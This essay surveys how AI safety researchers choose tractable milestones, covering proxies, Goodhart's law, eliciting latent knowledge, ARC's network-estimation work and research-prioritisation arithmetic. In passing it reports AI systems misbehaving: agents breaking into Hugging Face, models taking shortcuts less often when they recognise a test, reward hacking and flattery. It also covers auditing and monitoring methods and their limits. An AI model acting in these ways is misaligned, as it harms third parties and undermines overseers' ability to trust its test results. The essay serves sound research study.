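# Choosing intermediate milestones when the full AI safety problem looks intractable

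## What an intermediate milestone is and why safety researchers need one

An intermediate milestone is a problem that researchers solve as a step towards a larger one they cannot yet tackle. In AI safety, the larger problem is often alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. The systems that worry alignment researchers most do not exist yet, and the field has no agreed way to tell whether a method would work on them. So researchers pick smaller problems whose solutions they can recognise, though they disagree about how much those solutions help with the larger problem.

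### The alignment problem

The difficulty starts with how developers make these systems. A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs using a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights automatically, so nobody writes down the rules by which the network will act. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls AI "grown more than designed" in *An Alien Mind* (2026). The procedure adjusts the weights using examples called training data. Developers hold back other examples, called test data, to see how well the finished network handles cases it wasn't trained on. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and developers usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

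Developers therefore shape behaviour indirectly, by rewarding good conduct in training and hoping that it carries over. Pachocki distinguishes two things they hope for: that the system tries to accomplish the goal people set for it, and that it holds to general principles even when its instructions are unclear or its situation is unfamiliar. He considers the second more important in the long run. Both depend on generalization, meaning how a system behaves in circumstances unlike its training. His example is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (language models that take actions on computers by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents did not manipulate people to get in, but they crossed other boundaries, against the spirit of values they had learned in other settings.

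Pachocki writes that we have no satisfactory theory of generalization and are unlikely to get one soon, at least without help from more powerful AI. He concludes that being able to test alignment techniques by experiment is, for now, arguably more important than the techniques themselves. This approach relies heavily on experiments, and there are several reasons to doubt that they are adequate.

### Why the full problem looks intractable

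Experimenters can only work on the systems they have. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is hopeful about current systems. His team's best measure was automated auditing, in which one language model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Anthropic's models improved a lot on this measure over six months of 2025, and fairly simple changes to training reduced one well-known kind of misbehaviour to about zero. But Leike calls this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and judge what the models produce. He regards the hard part as unsolved. Once models act in ways that people cannot follow, developers would be raising a score on a test that they can neither inspect nor fully trust.

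A small version of this problem has already occurred. OpenAI (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long stretches, the one that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had not revealed, and OpenAI suspended access. It then built new tests from those failures and found that improving the model's results on them also made it safer in real use. This is encouraging for tests based on real incidents, but less so for the full safety problem, because the repair could begin only after something had gone wrong, and researchers worry that a future system's first serious failure might leave no chance of repair.

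A capable system may also behave differently because someone is testing it. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is in a test *evaluation awareness*. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line was added at the start stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

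A comparison at OpenAI found the opposite. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behavior in safety tests with their behavior at similar moments in real use, such as when an agent meets a warning or a restriction. All six did worse in the tests, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points according to *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (Gonzales, 2026). Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose moved its success rate substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose moved the rate substantially in the other.

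If both findings hold, evaluation awareness can make a safety score too high or too low, so a developer cannot correct for it by lowering every score a little. Published figures don't settle which direction the error takes for a given model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, signals inside the model tied awareness of a test to a concrete choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done.

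Even if models were perfectly candid, researchers would disagree about what success looks like. In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts such research by how people judge it. They judge some of it by a number, such as the rate at which a model cheats. Much of it resembles ordinary experimental science, where experts dispute an interpretation and further experiments narrow the dispute. The rest, such as working out what agency is or which dangers to plan for, people can judge only by thinking and arguing, and their record at that is poor. Carlsmith has met people who believe this conceptual kind is basically the only alignment research that matters and others who consider it basically irrelevant, and these two groups will not accept the same evidence of progress.

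Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay proposing that developers catch misaligned models by repeated trial and error, argues that a thorough understanding of alignment is unlikely to arrive in time, and that researchers are even less likely to know they have achieved it. Leike, also at Anthropic, is more optimistic about measurement. He lists several areas of alignment research where he thinks progress is already measurable, including the alignment of the models that companies release, which can be measured with automated auditing. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) says, "We cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it."

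### Target problems, milestones, proxies and benchmarks

Four related terms are easy to confuse. The *target problem* is the full problem that researchers want to solve but cannot yet attack or test directly. A *milestone* is a smaller problem with a recognisable solution, which researchers choose because solving it should help with the target problem or teach them something about it. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for something that nobody can measure. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems or methods.

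The target problem behind the shortcut experiment is to build a system that stays honest even where nobody can check its work. The share of runs in which a model cheats is a proxy for its honesty. A standard collection of such tasks, with a rule for counting a run as cheating, would be a benchmark. A training method that brought cheating close to zero across the benchmark, including on tasks its inventors had never seen, would be a milestone. Researchers could not tell from the score alone how much closer the method had brought them to solving the target problem.

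Many milestones involve no benchmark. A team might try to write a machine-checked proof that a piece of software does exactly what its designers specified. Such a proof is written in a formal language so that a computer can verify every step. Another team might try to guarantee that an image classifier withstands adversarial inputs, which are inputs chosen deliberately to make a system fail, such as a photograph with a few carefully altered pixels. Researchers can recognise a solution to such problems because the proof either succeeds or fails.

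### Three jobs for a milestone

People who disagree about whether a milestone is good often have different purposes in mind for it. A milestone can supply part of the eventual solution, test an approach, or coordinate a field.

Carlsmith gives the clearest case of a milestone meant to supply a part. He borrows from Leike the idea of an "alignment MVP" (for *minimum viable product*), an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person. So if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the MVP and then have its help. If they could not build the superintelligence unaided, they might still be able to build the MVP, and its help might be enough. The argument is attractive because it can be made without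 knowing how hard the target problem is. But Carlsmith acknowledges that research at the level of top experts might not be enough even in principle, and that people might reach the milestone with too little time or money left to use it.

A milestone that tests an approach doesn't have to be useful in itself. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued this in the comments on his essay *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025). He wrote that researchers can show a new insight is real by solving a problem that nobody else can solve. His example is the atomic physicists of 1945, who caused a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. The explosion mattered here as evidence for their theory. Marks accepts artificial problems, even ones invented after the insight, as long as they would be hard to solve without it.

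Tests of this sort tend to be better at showing that an approach fails than at showing that it works. Anthropic's essay proposes an exercise in which researchers who know all of a developer's safety checks try to build a misaligned model that passes them. Success would cast doubt on the checks, but the essay describes failure as only indirect evidence of safety, because a model could be misaligned in many ways that the team did not try.

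Marks is most concerned with a milestone's role in coordinating a field, and he uses an invented conversation to show what happens without that coordination. Alice, an alignment researcher, tells Bob that she wants AI systems to behave robustly as their developers intend. Bob asks whether she means that users should not be able to jailbreak them (trick them into breaking their rules). Alice says that is related but somewhat beside the point, because she is thinking of models whose goals differ from the intended ones. Bob suggests making models helpful and harmless, which he thought was already going well. Alice agrees that it is, except that models sometimes flatter people and sometimes write code that games the check on their work instead of doing what the user wanted (*reward hacking*). Bob asks whether her job is to find and fix those faults. Alice says some colleagues do that, but she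 sees the faults more as test cases for a general solution. A method that fixed reward hacking but not flattery would be good, she says, but she couldn't tell whether it was "real" progress without knowing how it worked.

Alice understands her subject, and each of her answers is reasonable. But Bob has in effect offered her a series of milestones, and she has no rule for judging how much any of them would count. Marks contrasts her with people who design neural network architectures. They try to lower *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, under fixed conditions. They may want something vaguer, such as networks that learn efficiently, but they trust the proxy enough to treat it as the goal. A newcomer can start working on it in their first week.

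Marks argues that alignment research suffers in several ways without a shared numerical measure of progress. Junior researchers do not know what to work on, so the field grows slowly. People argue about which lines of research are productive because nobody can tell. A small group of prominent figures ends up steering everyone else, and they may be wrong, especially as they disagree with one another. Researchers cannot tell whether a project is going well while they are working on it, and learn mainly from how colleagues receive the finished paper. Marks proposes scoring research tools by how much they help an automated investigator find faults in models. Critics reply that a bad measure is worse than none. Marks agrees, but thinks his could become a good one.

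### Goodhart's law

The critics are worried about Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. It is the tendency of a measure to stop reflecting what it was meant to measure once people optimise for it. Suppose a call centre manager wants customers' problems solved and notices that the best staff have the shortest calls, because they know the answers. The manager starts paying a bonus for short calls. Staff soon learn to transfer difficult callers to another department or hang up on them. Average call length falls, but more customers ring back angry, so short calls no longer indicate good service.

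Safety testing can fail in the same way without anyone meaning to cheat. Anthropic's essay recommends a procedure in which developers train a model, check it for signs of misalignment, adjust the training if they find any, and train again. Each round slightly favours models that pass the checks. After enough rounds, a model that passes may be well aligned, or it may have a fault that the checks don't catch. By the essay's estimate, a developer with many different, excellent checks could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without much harm, while one with only two or three checks and some bad luck could go wrong after a handful of rounds.

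Goodhart's law is a tendency whose strength varies a good deal. Marks points out that researchers have chased lower perplexity for years without the field filling up with tricks that improve only the score. The problem may be worse in alignment, because a capable model that recognises a safety test and has some reason to look good on it adds to the pressure developers already put on the score.

A team can therefore solve its milestone and still not know what it has learned about the target problem. Some such successes have carried over to harder problems and others have not, which raises the question of when solving the smaller problem counts as progress on the larger one.

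## Ways to make the problem smaller

Mathematicians teach students to solve a smaller problem first. In *How to Solve It*, George Polya advises a stuck student to look for a more accessible related problem. It may be a special case of the original, an analogous problem, or one that keeps part of the condition and drops the rest. The student then has to return to the original problem and still has to deal with whatever they dropped.

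John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wanted the field to take small problems more seriously. In *Some Drosophilae of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1989) notes that geneticists experiment on fruit flies rather than elephants, which are more useful animals, because they can keep a thousand flies in a bottle and breed a generation in two weeks. His draft proposes some "toy problems", several of them from chess, that could serve the same purpose in AI. He also complains that chess programming had become more of a sport and a business than a science. A machine had just beaten its first grandmaster, but it needed millions of times as much computation as the grandmaster did, so its makers could win without learning how a person plays well with so little computation.

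### Five simplifying moves

Alignment researchers have several ways to shrink their problem, and each one leaves a different debt to pay later.

Researchers can restrict the domain by studying the property they care about in fewer situations. A team that wants agents to report honestly on all their work might look only at programming tasks, where it can run the code and see whether the report was true. This leaves out situations where nobody can check the report, so the team would have to show that the result holds there too before relying on it.

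Researchers can aim for a weaker safety property. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, does this in *My research methodology*. He tries only to rule out "egregious misalignment", in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction, and leaves subtler failures for later. But a weaker property can be nearly as hard to secure as the full one. Christiano had described egregious misalignment as a strange and extreme failure, and a commenter objected that nobody could yet write down a training method that reliably avoided it. Christiano softened the wording but kept his view that good design should be able to prevent it.

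Most alignment research studies present systems in place of future ones. Present systems lack the abilities that would make a future system dangerous, and their work is easier for people to judge. Researchers therefore need a reason to expect their findings to hold for future systems. Sequent, a research group whose plans the newsletter Import AI (2026) describes, mainly aims to find principled grounds for believing that good behaviour in training and testing will carry over to long, large-scale tasks that developers cannot easily control. It calls the approach of most leading AI companies "essentially reactive". Christiano is fairly comfortable with using present systems as stand-ins. In *Returning to ARC*, from August 2026, he writes that a model that hacks into Hugging Face for a better score and a model that tries to take over a government need not differ in any conceptually surprising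 way. He still puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20–30%.

Researchers can also create a problem whose answer they know, for instance by training a fault into a model and asking colleagues to find it. They can then check what the colleagues find, but they must also show that faults nobody planted resemble the planted one.

The last of the five ways to make the problem smaller is to assume unlimited resources, usually computing power. It sounds the least practical, but the best argument for it comes from chess.

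### Assuming unlimited computing power

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He correctly concluded that there was a man inside, but he also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no move in chess follows necessarily from any other.

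*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes a procedure that would play chess perfectly. It first marks every position in which the game has ended as a win, a loss or a draw, then works backwards one move at a time to the opening position. An earlier position is a win if the player to move can reach a position already marked as a win for them, a loss if every move leads to a win for the opponent, and a draw otherwise. The procedure must finish because the rules end a game in a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so there are only finitely many games.

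No computer could choose a chess move by examining every possible game. *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* (Hsu, 2025) gives the arithmetic. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 such pairs gives 1,000<sup>40</sup>, or 10<sup>120</sup>. A machine that examined a million of these games every second would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move. Hsu estimates that modern hardware is about a hundred million times faster, which makes no practical difference.

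Shannon then suggested approximations that needed less computation, such as looking a few moves ahead and counting the pieces. A computer didn't beat the world chess champion until 1997. Shannon was a long way from a machine that played well, as Poe had been, but unlike Poe he knew what work the machine had to do.

In a 2015 essay on its approach, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) divided the open problems in AI into those that researchers could solve by brute force on a big enough computer and those that they could not solve even then. MIRI chose to work on the second kind. It looked for problems that would remain even after a drastic simplification, then kept the ones that researchers could start studying mathematically right away, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve, and that people could not safely hand over to a machine.

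Its main example is the problem of writing a program that makes as much diamond as possible. Suppose you have a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to robotic factories, and you don't care what else it destroys.

It helps to see first what brute force can do. Imagine an indestructible box that shows pictures, asks questions about them and gives each answer a score. A program could treat every possible short program as a guess about how the box works, throw out the guesses that contradict what it has observed, give more weight to the simpler ones that remain, and choose the answers that they predict will score best. It never needs to look inside a guess, because all it wants from each one is a predicted score. (If the box were breakable, the best plan might be to open it and fix the score at the maximum.)

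The program gets no score for diamond, so it has to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and count those with the right bonds. But a model that the program found by brute force has no part labelled "carbon". Even if a programmer attached the label, the program might later discover that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, and rebuild its model without anything that the label fits. MIRI wrote that nobody knew how to write this program for a computer of any size. Unlimited computing power removed the need for an efficient solution but left the conceptual problem of how to tie a goal to things in the world when the system builds its own model of the world.

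Work that assumes unlimited computing power obviously has to account for real limits later, and MIRI argued that this is normal. Chess programmers used Shannon's concepts even though nobody plays chess with his full procedure. A less obvious problem is that nobody can run the code. *Unbounded analysis*, an Alignment Forum essay on this approach, acknowledges that this makes some mistakes more likely to go unnoticed.

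Some readers thought the approach itself was the mistake. A commenter on *MIRI's Approach* wrote that if a problem still looks impossibly hard with unlimited computing power, perhaps the underlying assumptions are wrong, and suggested testing safety on groups of childlike AIs long before any became superintelligent. Developers have since built very capable systems without solving the diamond problem, by training networks whose internal models they cannot read. MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, later came to feel that their alignment research had failed. That is evidence against the method as a route to a finished solution, but weaker evidence against the diamond problem, which came up again when researchers started from a quite different simplification.

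### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) simplifies the situation but still assumes ordinary machine learning and requires that a solution use only a little more computing power than an unsafe system would. In its example, an owner keeps a diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that is too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI operates it. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the security camera will show. The AI searches through many sequences for one whose predicted video looks good to people.

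A powerful enough search might find a sequence of actions in which a thief takes the diamond while the camera still shows it in place. If the predictor predicts this video correctly, its internal calculations must somehow represent the tampering. The owner wants to train an extra component, the reporter, that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The problem of getting the reporter to answer truthfully is called *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK.

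The natural method is to train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure what happened, but this may not make it truthful in hard ones, because at least two kinds of reporter would do equally well in that training. One, the *direct translator*, converts the predictor's internal picture into human terms. The other, the *human simulator*, works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when the owner needs the reporter.

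Christiano and colleagues treat the search for a better method as a game. A *builder* proposes a way to train the reporter, and a *breaker* describes a situation in which that training would produce a bad reporter. The builder can reply that the situation is implausible, but a single plausible counterexample defeats the proposal, however unlikely it is. The breaker must show the reporter giving a plainly wrong answer to a plain question that the AI understands, when the AI's own calculations already contain the right answer. Borderline cases don't count, so ELK in this form also weakens the property.

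The rounds of the game go roughly like this:

- The builder has a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool other people watching. The operator knows the truth and can supply correct answers, which makes this a case of planting a known answer. The breaker replies that a reporter could reason as well as any human possibly could, catch every trick a human operator would think of, and still miss an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no human knows.
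- The builder gives people AI assistants so that they can learn such facts. The breaker replies that training a network may be a much cheaper way to acquire knowledge than doing science that people can follow. A model that predicts how proteins fold, for example, could cost far less to train than one that can also explain why.
- The builder lets people adopt whatever picture of the world predicts the videos best. The breaker replies that this picture may have no place for "diamond" or "robber". It might record only what is at each point in space, and then people would not know how to use it to answer the question.

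The last of these counterexamples is MIRI's diamond problem again. MIRI reached it while assuming the programmer had infinite computing power, and ARC reached it while assuming the builder's computing power was limited. This is some reason to think the difficulty is part of alignment itself and doesn't come from either set of assumptions.

Christiano and colleagues hold proposals to such a harsh rule because they fear that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability could fail soon afterwards, too quickly for anyone to replace it. The rule also speeds up research, because it is easier to think of one way a method could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice. A researcher can reject an idea in an afternoon without training anything. In *My research methodology*, Christiano guessed there was a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible failure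 story. Even if the search failed, he expected it to turn up simple hard cases that showed why.

The game's results depend heavily on what counts as "plausible". The breaker assumes that the predictor is a tidy web of variables linked by probabilities (a *Bayes net*), which no real network is. Christiano and colleagues argue that a real predictor would probably do something similar some of the time, and that it would be strange for a method to work on the messy version and fail on the tidy one. The breaker can also tell a story that turns out to be impossible. Christiano once defeated one of his own proposals with a story about an AI that simulates the world atom by atom, then noticed that such a simulation would have to contain the computer running it, which is impossible. He withdrew the story, but a less extreme version still defeated the proposal.

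The Alignment Research Center acknowledges a more serious drawback, which is that the method may completely miss strategies that exploit how realistic models are built. If the networks that developers train nearly always become direct translators, the rule rejects a good solution because of a case that rarely occurs. Finding out would require training networks, and *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) reports that ELK made philosophical sense but was hard to turn into experiments on current models.

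### What the Alignment Research Center has solved

In its 2021 report, ARC was optimistic that by the end of 2022 there would be significant progress towards either solving ELK or clearly understanding why it is hard. ELK remains unsolved, and ARC now works on something several steps removed from it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes the first of those steps in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The method is to find the usual reason for the prediction that the camera will show a diamond, which is that the diamond is there, and to raise an alarm whenever the predictor makes that prediction for another reason. This requires explaining what a network does in a form that a computer can use, even if no person could follow it. For some years ARC had no standard for how good such an explanation needed to be. According to its *Competing with sampling*, ARC found one in 2025. An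 explanation should let a computer estimate a network's average behaviour at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would, for the same amount of computation.

An example in that post shows why beating random sampling would matter for safety. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions occur together, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of all three is one in 10<sup>18</sup>, so a tester using random inputs would need about 10<sup>18</sup> of them to see a catastrophe. A tester who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, using about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results.

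The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has met this standard for a simple kind of network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, a paper from May 2026, studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which pass numbers through a series of layers, with weights set at random. The task is to estimate a network's average output over random inputs. Sampling needs about 1/ε² inputs to get a typical error of ε, and each input takes about n² steps in a network with n neurons per layer, so the total is about n²/ε² steps. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the new method needs about n/ε² steps, which makes it n times faster. It starts with a statistical description of the inputs (their averages, their spread and how they vary together) and calculates from the weights how each layer changes that description, without ever running the network.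 On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. ARC had already met the standard on several purely mathematical problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true.

This is a success by a standard that ARC set in advance, and ARC says the standard helped it find the details that made the method work. But the method relies on the weights being random. ARC compares the result to part of the first step in a proof by induction, in which a mathematician proves the simplest case and then shows that each case leads to the next. The simplest case here is a network before training. The next step is to follow the network as training changes it, which ARC expects to be much harder. Even for random networks, the method gets worse as the number of layers grows, and ARC is running a public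 contest to improve it, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the most recent overview on the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) blog, acknowledges gaps in the rest of the plan. ARC needs to detect the structure that training adds to a network, but it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of that kind. It has also spent very little time on real-world data. Work on the alarm for predictions made for the wrong reason, which connected this research to the vault, is mostly on hold because nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical claim.

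Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026. His most ambitious goals are to explain trained networks automatically and efficiently, to do so for networks trained on real data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that sampling cannot. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving these goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

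### When the simplification removes the difficulty

The main objection to all of these moves, including ARC's use of random networks, is that a simplification can remove what made the problem hard. *Unbounded analysis* describes a clear case. Suppose you want to understand how an AI could design a more capable successor and be confident that it will keep the same goals. With unlimited computing power, it seems the AI could simulate the successor exactly and check what it does. But an AI has to be larger than any successor it simulates exactly, so each generation would be weaker than the last. Assuming exact simulation therefore removes the hard part, which is how an AI can trust a successor more capable than itself.

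The essay recommends stating exactly what the simplification removed, then requiring a solution to handle it. In this case, the AI must approve its successor without being able to predict the successor's every action. Nobody could solve that version even with unlimited computing power, which suggested that it still contained something worth understanding. According to the essay, one warning sign is that the paper was too easy to write. A paper can also hide the difficulty behind a symbol. For example, a philosopher could write a formal paper on chess in terms of the "ideal goodness" of each move, and nobody would notice that the paper lacked a way to calculate it until a programmer tried to code it.

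Researchers can test for this before they start by naming the difficulty in the target problem and checking that the small problem still has it. ELK passes this test. Its difficulty is that a truthful reporter and a misleading one can give the same answers on every example people can check, and the SmartVault keeps this difficulty while leaving out nearly everything else about a real AI system.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) random networks leave out the difficulty of the full problem, at least if that difficulty is that training can build a hidden and harmful pattern of behaviour into a network, because networks with random weights have not been trained. Much smaller trained networks can keep the difficulty. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained models, and ARC says that matching sampling on most of the larger ones, including one with only 432 parameters, would be a major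 research breakthrough. We would learn more about alignment from success on these models than from a faster method for random networks a million times their size.

The test has a limit, because researchers can only check for difficulties they have thought of. MIRI's essay describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an automated search to design a circuit to produce a regular electrical oscillation. One circuit the search found had no oscillator in the usual sense. It used the circuit board's tracks as a radio antenna and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If Bird and Layzell had run the search on a simulated board with every feature they considered relevant, they would have left out radio waves and never learned that this could happen.

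## Deciding which smaller problem to attempt first

Researchers who have found several smaller problems worth solving still have to choose where to start. An easy problem will probably yield a result, but often one that people expected. They would learn more from solving a hard problem, but they probably won't manage to solve it. Simple arithmetic can help them choose, as long as they treat the numbers as rough estimates.

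### What a success would teach

Suppose a team has a new method for training honest agents and gives it a 10% chance of scaling, meaning it would keep working on systems much more capable than today's. The team can attempt an easy milestone or a hard one. It would have an 80% chance of passing the easy one if the method scales and a 60% chance if it doesn't. For the hard one, those chances would be 50% and 5%.

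Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives the probability that the method scales once the team has passed:

P(scales | pass) = P(scales) × P(pass | scales) ÷ P(pass)

For the easy milestone, the overall chance of passing is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.62, and a pass raises the team's belief from 10% to 0.08 ÷ 0.62, or about 13%. For the hard milestone, the chance of passing is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095, and a pass raises the belief to 0.05 ÷ 0.095, or about 53%. That increase would be enough to change most teams' plans, but the team would pass the hard milestone less than one time in ten.

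How much a pass should raise the team's confidence depends on how much more likely a pass is if the method scales than if it doesn't. A method that scales is ten times as likely to pass the hard milestone as one that doesn't, but only a third more likely to pass the easy one. The team would have to pass about eight independent easy milestones to gain as much confidence as it would from passing the hard one. This is why Marks suggests that researchers demonstrate a new insight on a problem that nobody can solve without it.

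A failure at either milestone lowers the belief to just over 5%, so the team learns about the same amount from it. Averaged over passes and failures, the hard milestone removes about eight times as much of the team's uncertainty (0.095 bits compared with 0.012). If the team only wants to know whether its method scales, it should choose the hard milestone unless that would take at least eight times as long. But it may also want a working part of the eventual solution, or a finished project for a student, and the calculation doesn't account for either.

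### Which part of a plan to do first

A plan often has several parts that must all succeed. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, used to start such plans with the easiest part. He often then hit a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and had to throw away the whole plan, including the parts he had finished. His essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* recommends starting with the part that gives the most information per unit of time. For a team that gives up at the first failure, this is the part with the highest chance of failure per week of work.

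The rule follows from comparing two orders. Suppose part A takes *a* weeks and succeeds with probability *p*, while part B takes *b* weeks and succeeds with probability *q*. A team that starts with A always spends *a* weeks on it, and spends *b* more only if A succeeds, so it expects to work for *a* + *pb* weeks. A team that starts with B expects to work for *b* + *qa* weeks. Starting with A is quicker when

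*a* + *pb* < *b* + *qa*

which rearranges to

(1 − *p*) ÷ *a* > (1 − *q*) ÷ *b*

Each side is one part's chance of failure divided by the weeks it takes. The rule also works for longer plans, because swapping two neighbouring parts leaves the expected time on all the others unchanged. The team can keep swapping neighbours until the whole list is in order.

Suppose A takes 10 weeks and succeeds 90% of the time, while B takes 4 weeks and succeeds 30% of the time. If the team starts with A, it expects to work for 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 13.6 weeks. If it starts with B, it expects to work for 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 7 weeks. The plan has a 27% chance of success in either order, but if the plan fails, the team usually finds out sooner by starting with B.

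Starting with the hardest part isn't always best. In one of Steinhardt's examples, an easy task takes half an hour and succeeds 90% of the time, while a hard one takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. The formula above puts the easy task first, but it assumes that people discover a failure only at the end of a task. If they might discover it at any moment, it is slightly better to start with the hard task.

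Steinhardt also advises quickly checking whether each part can work before doing any part properly. A team that needs a large dataset, for instance, can download a few thousand examples and read some of them before building anything to process the rest.

### Whether the field has a central bottleneck

The ordering rule saves time on plans that fail. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, makes a stronger claim that applies even to plans that succeed. He argues that a subproblem is worthless unless its solution will still be useful once the field's central bottleneck is solved. Suppose the bottleneck in understanding neural networks is that nobody knows which units to describe them in. If a team spends years cataloguing what individual neurons do, and the right units turn out not to be neurons, most of the catalogue may be useless, even if it is accurate.

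Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned, replies that many fields have no single bottleneck. In car safety, for example, seat belts, airbags and better roads each saved lives without engineers first having to discover one central principle. In a field like that, researchers can work on the subproblems in any order, and each solution keeps most of its value.

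Wentworth thinks alignment has such bottlenecks. In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, he says its hard parts include understanding agency better and understanding what happens inside "magic black boxes", and that a problem that looks fairly solvable is probably not one of them. He says the most common mistake among alignment researchers is to look for clever ways around the hard parts, most often by planning to hand them to a future AI. Carlsmith's alignment MVP is a plan of this kind. Wentworth also thinks that avoiding the hard parts explains why alignment research so rarely builds on earlier work. A commenter asked what to do if a hard part is impossible, and suggested trying to prove it, since such a proof often shows how to restate the problem.

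A related forum post, *Focus on the Hardest Part First*, warns that working on an easy part with quick feedback can feel like constant progress even when the plan is doomed. One reader replied with the example of a company building a childcare booking site. The company wants its calendar to always be accurate and available, but computer scientists have proved that a system spread over several computers cannot guarantee both when the connection between them fails. If the company insisted on solving this problem first, it would never open. Ordinary workarounds are good enough, and its time is better spent on other problems.

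The post's author replied that a childcare company can make money from partial solutions, whereas an AI built on a 90% solution to alignment would still kill everyone. The reader considered that an open question and suggested that the disagreement might depend on whether one self-improving AI will end up controlling everything. The arithmetic behind the ordering rule assumes that a plan with one failed part is worth nothing, so people who think partial solutions have value have less reason to follow the rule.

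Wentworth's test is useful even to someone who doubts that alignment has a single bottleneck. For any proposed milestone, a team can ask which future discoveries would make a solution obsolete. A method tied to one way of describing networks is more likely to become obsolete than a collection of difficult test cases, because researchers could try the test cases on any method.

### Older advice on choosing problems

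Writers on alignment often call its hard parts "Hamming problems", after the mathematician Richard Hamming. In a 1986 talk, *You and Your Research*, he described joining the chemists' lunch table at Bell Labs and asking them what the important problems in their field were. A week or so later he asked which important problems they were working on. He had to eat elsewhere after he eventually asked why they were working on things they did not think were important.

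Hamming's definition of an important problem differs from the one people now associate with him, because it requires a way to attack the problem. He did not count time travel, teleportation or antigravity as important for this reason, and said that nobody at Bell Labs worked on them, though any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. By his definition, even a central bottleneck isn't yet an important problem if nobody knows how to approach it.

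Hamming said that great scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind while they look for a way to attack them, and drop everything else when they find one. He repeated a story, which he could not vouch for, that physicists at Berkeley had collected data that would have revealed nuclear fission, but were too busy building equipment to analyse it. A safety researcher who can't yet attack a bottleneck can keep it on a similar list, work on something tractable, and check each new result against the list.

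*How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, by the biologist Uri Alon (2009), separates the two qualities that Hamming combined. It plots problems on a graph by feasibility, measured for example by how long a project should take, and by interest, meaning how much the project should add to knowledge. A researcher can cross out any problem that another one beats on both axes. The remaining problems form a Pareto front, and the choice among them depends on the researcher's career stage. Alon recommends an easy problem for a new graduate student, who needs quick encouragement, and a problem that is both feasible and interesting for a postdoctoral researcher, who has little time. The head of a new laboratory might take on a grand challenge that divides into many smaller projects.

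Alon's method would keep both milestones in the Bayes example, since the easy one is more feasible and the hard one is more informative. A student might reasonably choose the easy one and an established laboratory the hard one. The method eliminates problems that are both difficult and uninformative, which Alon thinks are common because people assume hard work must be good work.

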